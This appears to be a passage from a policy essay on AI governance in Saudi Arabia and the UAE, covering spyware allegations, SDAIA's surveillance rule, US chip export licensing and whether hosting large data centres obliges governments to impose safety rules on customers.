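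In Saudi Arabia, the best-known allegations concern Pegasus, spyware that takes over a particular person's phone. Arab Center Washington DC cites reports that it infected devices belonging to friends and relatives of Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in 2018. The Saudi and UAE governments both denied in July 2021 that they had used such spyware against journalists and activists. Computer Weekly quotes Duaa Dhainy, a researcher at the European Saudi Organization for Human Rights, who fears, based on the state's use of older tools, that the kingdom "will use AI to pursue human rights defenders".

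Arab Center Washington DC argues that Gulf ethics frameworks exempt security uses. That is wrong about SDAIA's principles, whose rule against mass surveillance covers all public bodies. This rule is the best evidence against the political explanation because it is a written limit on the state, but SDAIA gave no one the power to enforce it against the police. Europe has security exemptions too, since the EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, but Europeans can still turn to courts and newspapers that their governments do not control.

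American policy could make the omission more serious. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights worries that looser export controls will add AI to the tools that states in the region have used against activists, journalists and academics. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies have been able to buy advanced chips without a licence, so BIS no longer has a routine opportunity to ask Emirati security agencies how they will use them.

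### Reliance on Washington

American chip licences cannot explain the earliest gaps, because the UAE wrote its strategy in 2018 and Saudi Arabia published its own in 2020, years before BIS extended its chip rules to either country.

The explanation better fits a narrower gap in later texts. Neither government's main AI policies specify which foreigners may rent computing power or train models in its data centres, while US licences probably did. Officials had little need to write such rules while BIS wrote them. They did write ordinary cybersecurity rules, and the UAE published its national policy on AI security eight days before the licence change.

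*U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships differ considerably in how much operational control the United States keeps and how much sovereignty the host has. Saudi Arabia's Humain still needs licences, but the UAE's G42 does not. If Emirati officials had been leaving customer rules to Washington, they now have a reason to write their own. There is no public sign of such rules so far, though a few months is a short time to draft a national policy.

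### Does hosting bring duties?

Defenders of the Gulf's priorities can point to the harms its officials are most likely to face. A ministry that uses an American model to process visas is much more likely to leak a file or wrongly reject an applicant than to cause a pandemic. The model's developer has the engineers and access needed to test for dangerous abilities, and a ministry in Riyadh would mostly repeat that work badly. Omar Al Olama defended a similar order of priorities at the UN in July 2026, saying that "tyrannical AI" could be avoided and that access to technology and infrastructure must come first (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

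This argument is a good account of what a visa office should worry about, but it is weaker for a government hosting a planned five-gigawatt campus, which could train models as well as run them. The developer may be abroad, but the building, electricity and staff are in Abu Dhabi. If a customer there trained a dangerous model and refused to stop, Emirati authorities would be the ones who could enter the site and cut the power.

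The idea that host countries should accept conditions predates the recent deals. A Transformer article from about late 2024 discusses "conditional compute sharing", in which Washington supplies chips in return for security commitments. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggests that this could grow into a "chips-for-peace-style" international regime for governing AI. The known US conditions covered security and access, so a regime for model safety would need to go further. The UAE's exemption from most licensing has also weakened Washington's bargaining position.

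A host government that inspected every computing job in the name of safety could see its customers' secrets, which is a serious objection given both states' records of surveillance. Narrower rules would avoid much of this danger because officials would not need to read anyone's prompts. Each government could require data centres to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, and require those customers to publish a frontier safety framework and have outsiders check their tests. G42 already publishes such a framework, so the UAE could start by requiring one from the companies that rent computing power from G42.
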